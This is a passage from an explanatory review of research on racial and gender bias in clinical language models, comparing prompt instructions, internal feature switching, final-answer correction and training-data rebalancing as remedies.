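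Other instructions reduced accuracy more. In Benkirane and colleagues' tests, a request to be fair nearly removed GPT-4 Turbo's ethnic bias by one measure, but the model's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points for male, female and neutral cases alike. No single instruction worked best across the models they tested. When Wang and colleagues told every model in a team to set aside stereotypes, the racial gap usually widened.

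None of these instructions included real prevalence figures. A program could use such figures to draw each patient's sex and race at random, then state them in the request. As long as the model followed the request, its patients would match the population regardless of what it had learned. This would be a practical repair for teaching cases, but it would not show what caused the bias.

A more informative test would be to include the real share of women among patients with rheumatoid arthritis in the prompt and leave each patient's sex unspecified. If the model still generates only women, a wrong estimate of prevalence can't be the whole problem.

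### Switching off a race feature

Researchers can also change what happens inside a model. Ahsan and Wallace used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. They found the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or White patient. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

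Strengthening this feature raised the share of patients whom Gemma 2 judged at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race. These figures show that the link exists, but they don't measure how much it matters in normal use, because an artificial boost may be much stronger than anything an ordinary note would cause.

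The researchers then switched the feature off and had the model invent patients again. The table shows the share of Black patients.

| Condition | No repair | Instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature reduced the share more than the instruction did, but it had little effect on real hospital notes. Ahsan and Wallace added "African-American" or "white" to the notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also tested decisions about pain medication. In all five comparisons, the model leaned towards "yes" more strongly for one race than the other. Switching off the race features left this gap unchanged in three comparisons and narrowed it slightly in two. An instruction to make no assumptions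 based on race narrowed it in four, but reversed the gap for cocaine abuse, so that the model leaned more towards "yes" for White patients. Ahsan and Wallace measured how strongly the model leaned, which doesn't show whether its answers became more accurate.

Race may be harder to remove from notes because a model stores it in more places. In OLMo, Ahsan and colleagues could change an invented patient's sex every time by replacing activity in a single layer, one of the processing steps that text passes through. Changing the patient's race took several layers and worked less reliably. In a real note, race may also be hard to separate from medical details the model needs. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) extends this kind of work to three other open models by changing the activity of individual neurons that respond to words about race and ethnicity.

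These experiments locate a link inside the model but don't show its origin. A feature that connects Black patients with cocaine could accurately reflect the training text or exaggerate it, and switching the feature off would have the same effect either way.

### Correcting the final answer

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner reported a repair that changes neither the training text nor the model's internal numbers. They gave Llama 3.1 hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases, such as diabetes or gout. Changing the patient's stated gender changed the answer for 25.1% of the summaries on average, and for 53.5% when the question was about hypertension.

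The method compares the answer the model favors partway through its layers with the one it favors at the last layer. If the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method pushes the final answer further in that direction. If the model favored "yes" early on but the preference barely strengthened, the method pushes the answer towards "no". It does not change any other answers.

The share of answers that changed with gender fell to 21.5% on average and to 38.0% for hypertension, though it rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points for two other diseases. Accuracy rose by roughly 1 percentage point, as the method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and turned 1.3% of its right answers wrong. By contrast, asking the same model to reason step by step turned 47.5% of its right answers wrong.

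This repair comes closest to showing that something goes wrong after a model has learned from its training text. In most errors where the internal preference had grown stronger, that preference was for the right answer but the model wrote the wrong one. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about 86% of the model's errors were on summaries that it judged correctly when the gender was switched, so missing knowledge explains few of the errors.

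But a model can change its answers often without favoring either sex, as Nemotron's triage scores illustrated. Sakib and colleagues also stated the gender in the request without changing the summary, so in one of the two versions the request may have contradicted the summary's pronouns, which could have confused the model. The result suggests that the last step adds errors, but it doesn't show that this step amplifies an association between a disease and men or women.

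### Repair the text or the model?

Two studies of training text reach opposite conclusions about where to address bias. Soetan argues in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* that rebalancing the data is "unlikely to be sufficient", because most of ClinicalBERT's significant differences between groups went in the opposite direction from the word counts in the hospital notes. Thaler and colleagues, who compared OLMo with its training text, recommend addressing bias in the data and call later repairs costly and insufficient.

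The baseline for Soetan's conclusion is weak, because the word counts include notes that never state the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the MIMIC discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace used mention race. The model may still have picked up indirect clues to it, since Ahsan and Wallace's single feature could partly distinguish Black patients' notes from White patients' notes.

Even with a perfect baseline, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A model that exaggerates an imbalance in its training text still depends on that text, so an even split in the notes could leave it no imbalance to exaggerate. Rebalancing would fail only if the bias came from somewhere other than the notes, such as the general text that ClinicalBERT's predecessor was trained on, or a tendency to favor certain words whatever the notes contain. Soetan didn't test either possibility by retraining the model.

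Thaler and colleagues have better evidence for their view, because the differences between jobs in the pretrained model's output followed those in the text. But if the model's general shift towards men was real, a model trained on balanced text would still have made most workers male.

Their post-training figures also suggest that simply rebalancing the data may not remove the bias. In the example answers used to train OLMo, men made up 72% of the gendered words near computing and mathematics jobs, yet the trained model described workers in those jobs as almost evenly split. Women made up 52% of the gendered words near installation and repair jobs, but by a rough calculation about three quarters of the workers the model described were men. The gender balance of the examples for each kind of job poorly predicted the balance in the model's output. These examples were a small addition to the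 pretraining text, so rebalancing all of the text might work better.

Neither study changed the pretraining text, so neither could test its recommendation. To decide between the two recommendations, researchers should train copies of the same model on original and rebalanced medical text, then compare the copies' probabilities before any post-training. Both copies should start from the same point and read the same amount of text. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification can vary widely between otherwise identical runs.

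Researchers would learn more from several versions of the training text, each with a different share of women among the patients with one disease, than from a single balanced version. The table shows women's share of the patients in the model's output under four explanations. In the amplification column, the model squares the odds that a patient is a woman, and in the column for a general lean, it halves them.

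| Women in the training text | Reflection | Amplification | General lean towards men | Bias from other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 43% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 54% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 67% | 90% |

Rebalancing the text to 50% removes the bias whether the model reflects it or amplifies it, so Thaler and colleagues could be right about the remedy even if the model amplifies the bias. Soetan would be right if the model leaned towards men regardless of what the text contained, or if its bias came from other text.

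Rebalancing race would be harder than rebalancing sex. Researchers could change the race in the few notes that state it, but indirect clues would remain in the rest. If the bias persisted, they might wrongly attribute it to the model when the association was still in the text.

Researchers could avoid this problem by planting an association of known strength. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models that were deliberately trained on biased answers, such as ones that linked women with a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis or Asian patients with low doses of medicine. To measure amplification, researchers could instead plant the association in 60% of the relevant training cases and see whether it appears in 60% of the model's answers or in 90%.

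The balanced copy might not be the better one to use in a clinic. A model trained on an even split might miss rheumatoid arthritis in women, who get it more often, and suspect it too often in men. Researchers would also need to test both copies on real diagnoses.
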